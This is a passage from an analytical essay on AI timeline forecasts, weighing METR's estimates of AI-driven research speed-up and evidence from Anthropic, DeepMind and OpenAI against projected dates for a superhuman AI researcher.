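Lifland and colleagues kept only the model runs that matched the new figure, and the median SAR date in those runs was February 2027. Most of these runs assume that AI already had good research taste in September 2026. In the median run, it was as good as a median human researcher's. AI therefore needs little further improvement to reach SAR, and in the model automation also speeds up the remaining work.

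The date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Most runs that reach 1.7 in November start below 1.2 in the spring and grow faster. The extrapolation below is much simpler than the model, but it shows why the May figure matters. It assumes AI's gain, the speed-up minus 1, keeps growing at the same exponential rate until progress is ten times as fast as it would be without AI.

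| Speed-up in May | Speed-up in November | Doubling time of the gain | Tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 months | July 2027 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 months | November 2027 |
| 1.4 | 1.7 | 7.4 months | early 2029 |
| 1.2 | 1.3 | 10.3 months | early 2031 |

The first and third rows match for the present, but their dates are a year and a half apart. In the last row, METR's 1.4 estimate implies the November figure, and the tenfold pace arrives more than three years later than in the second row. The dates aren't forecasts, since growth may not be exponential, but the differences between them show how much they depend on figures that nobody has measured well.

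The group also tried several simpler methods.

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, runs matching 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Linear trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | during 2027 |
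| Exponential trend in self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |

The research-taste trend gives July or September, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about its parameters. The trend in uplift per index point gives December if the staff surveys are accurate. It gives July if AI had no meaningful effect a year earlier, because the whole speed-up would then have happened within twelve months.

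Most of these methods leave out further acceleration from automation, so their dates may be too late, but self-reported uplift may also be exaggerated. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year only if a software intelligence explosion happens, so it isn't evidence about whether one will. Several of the methods use data from Anthropic, so the agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

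All the forecasters now expect SAR in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI down. Kokotajlo's previous median was around the end of 2028. Lifland's forecast has moved further, since his August median in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* was January 2030 even for AC, an easier milestone. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028, although METR's evidence is about AI research and not directly about how quickly AI will master other fields.

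In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz notes that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can dramatically change when things happen.

### Why the model missed

Lifland and colleagues considered different parameter values and changes to the model's structure, but reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidates concerns coding just before AC.

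A rough calculation with the model's formulas shows why the explanation for the speed-up matters. If software usually supplies half of progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires software to improve 2.4 times as fast. The calculation also assumes that labour and compute have equal weight and that ρ is −0.15. If all the gain comes from coding, programmers must be working about 6.6 times as fast as without AI. If AI has also made the choice of experiments 1.5 times as good, programmers need to be only about 2.7 times as fast.

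Both versions fit the same measurement but have different implications for SAR. Faster coding brings AC closer, but its benefits level off as experiments become the bottleneck, while better taste keeps speeding up research after AC. The February 2027 date relies on runs in which AI's taste is already quite good. METR found that AI can't yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training, which is some reason to doubt that its taste is that good. If faster coding explains more of the acceleration than those runs assume, SAR is probably further away.

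### Evidence from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. DeepMind credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International.

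The two statements may conflict less than they seem to. AI can help with a lot of work and still speed up overall progress by only 10 or 20%, which would be hard to see in this kind of index. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. DeepMind's situation may also have changed within the month.

Tadepalli sees DeepMind's recent success as evidence against a large AI-driven speed-up anywhere. Six months earlier, DeepMind's public models were far behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but by November they had roughly caught up. If better internal AI were the main driver of progress, the leaders should have pulled further ahead. This is suggestive, but public releases don't show how far apart the companies' internal models are, and DeepMind may have caught up by spending more on compute.

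OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its researchers use AI to write code faster and run more experiments, but warns that bottlenecks will probably keep overall progress from matching those gains. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that by November, agents could complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Such unevenness makes the last few tasks very important under the 1/(1 − f) rule.

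Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the internal data from OpenAI and Google to challenge forecasts based on METR's time horizon. Extrapolating from capability scores gives the best AI a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability on 1 September. Naam finds that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own research tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times when Naam compares the same models. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied.

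A constant gap would delay forecasts by a fixed amount. A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, or two and a half years at the recent rate of 131 days per doubling. But forecasters who require a horizon of a year or more for AC presumably already allow for some difference between benchmark tasks and real ones. Slower growth matters more because it delays every later doubling, though four months of data from one company can't establish a trend.

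Measuring at 80% reliability also makes the real horizons look especially short. Agents that complete nearly half of tasks lasting a few hours have a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, about ten times the 80% figure. This difference greatly affects how useful the agents are if people can easily check the results.

Naam's evidence bears less directly on the November forecasts, which rely on the pace of progress and uplift rather than on time horizons. It also includes little or nothing from Anthropic, which may be further ahead. Naam blames Anthropic for the missing evidence and calls its redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

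### What a single year of data can show

A temporary cause could produce the same acceleration as a feedback loop. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which were a new method, rather than to AI's help with research. The scores of Anthropic's public models alone could also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. Mowshowitz argues that the scores of newer internal models rule this out, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

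Even if the faster pace lasts, METR's comparison of two periods can't show whether progress is still speeding up. Anthropic's index might have grown at a steady 1.9 times its old rate all year, or its pace might have climbed evenly from 1 to 2.8 times that rate. In both cases, the index gains about 29 points for the year. Over the next twelve months, it will gain another 29 points if the first pattern continues, or about 55 if the second does.

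Cotra's argument that superintelligence could arrive within a year depends on something like the second pattern, in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

The returns to research effort, r, are even harder to infer, because the estimate depends on labour uplift as well as the pace. The table uses the same assumptions as before: before the acceleration, software tripled each year and supplied half of progress; labour and experiments have equal weight; and λ is 1. The further assumptions are that AI labour caused all of the acceleration and that the faster pace has lasted a year.

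| Overall pace | Labour uplift now | Implied β | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 12 | 0.11 | 9 |
| 1.9 | 27 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 | 12 | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 4 | 0.12 | 8 |

With these weights and a fixed stock of experiment compute, progress accelerates by itself only if r is above 2. Changing the pace from 1.9 to 1.4, which METR also considers, moves r from far above 2 to below it. A lower uplift raises r because it means researchers needed less extra effort to get the same progress. If extra experiment compute caused part of the acceleration, all these values of r are wrong.

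By May 2027, the steady pace would add about 14 points to the index and the rising one about 24. That gap should make the two patterns easier to tell apart, unless Anthropic's models have by then run out of room to improve on its benchmarks, which METR says are increasingly saturated.
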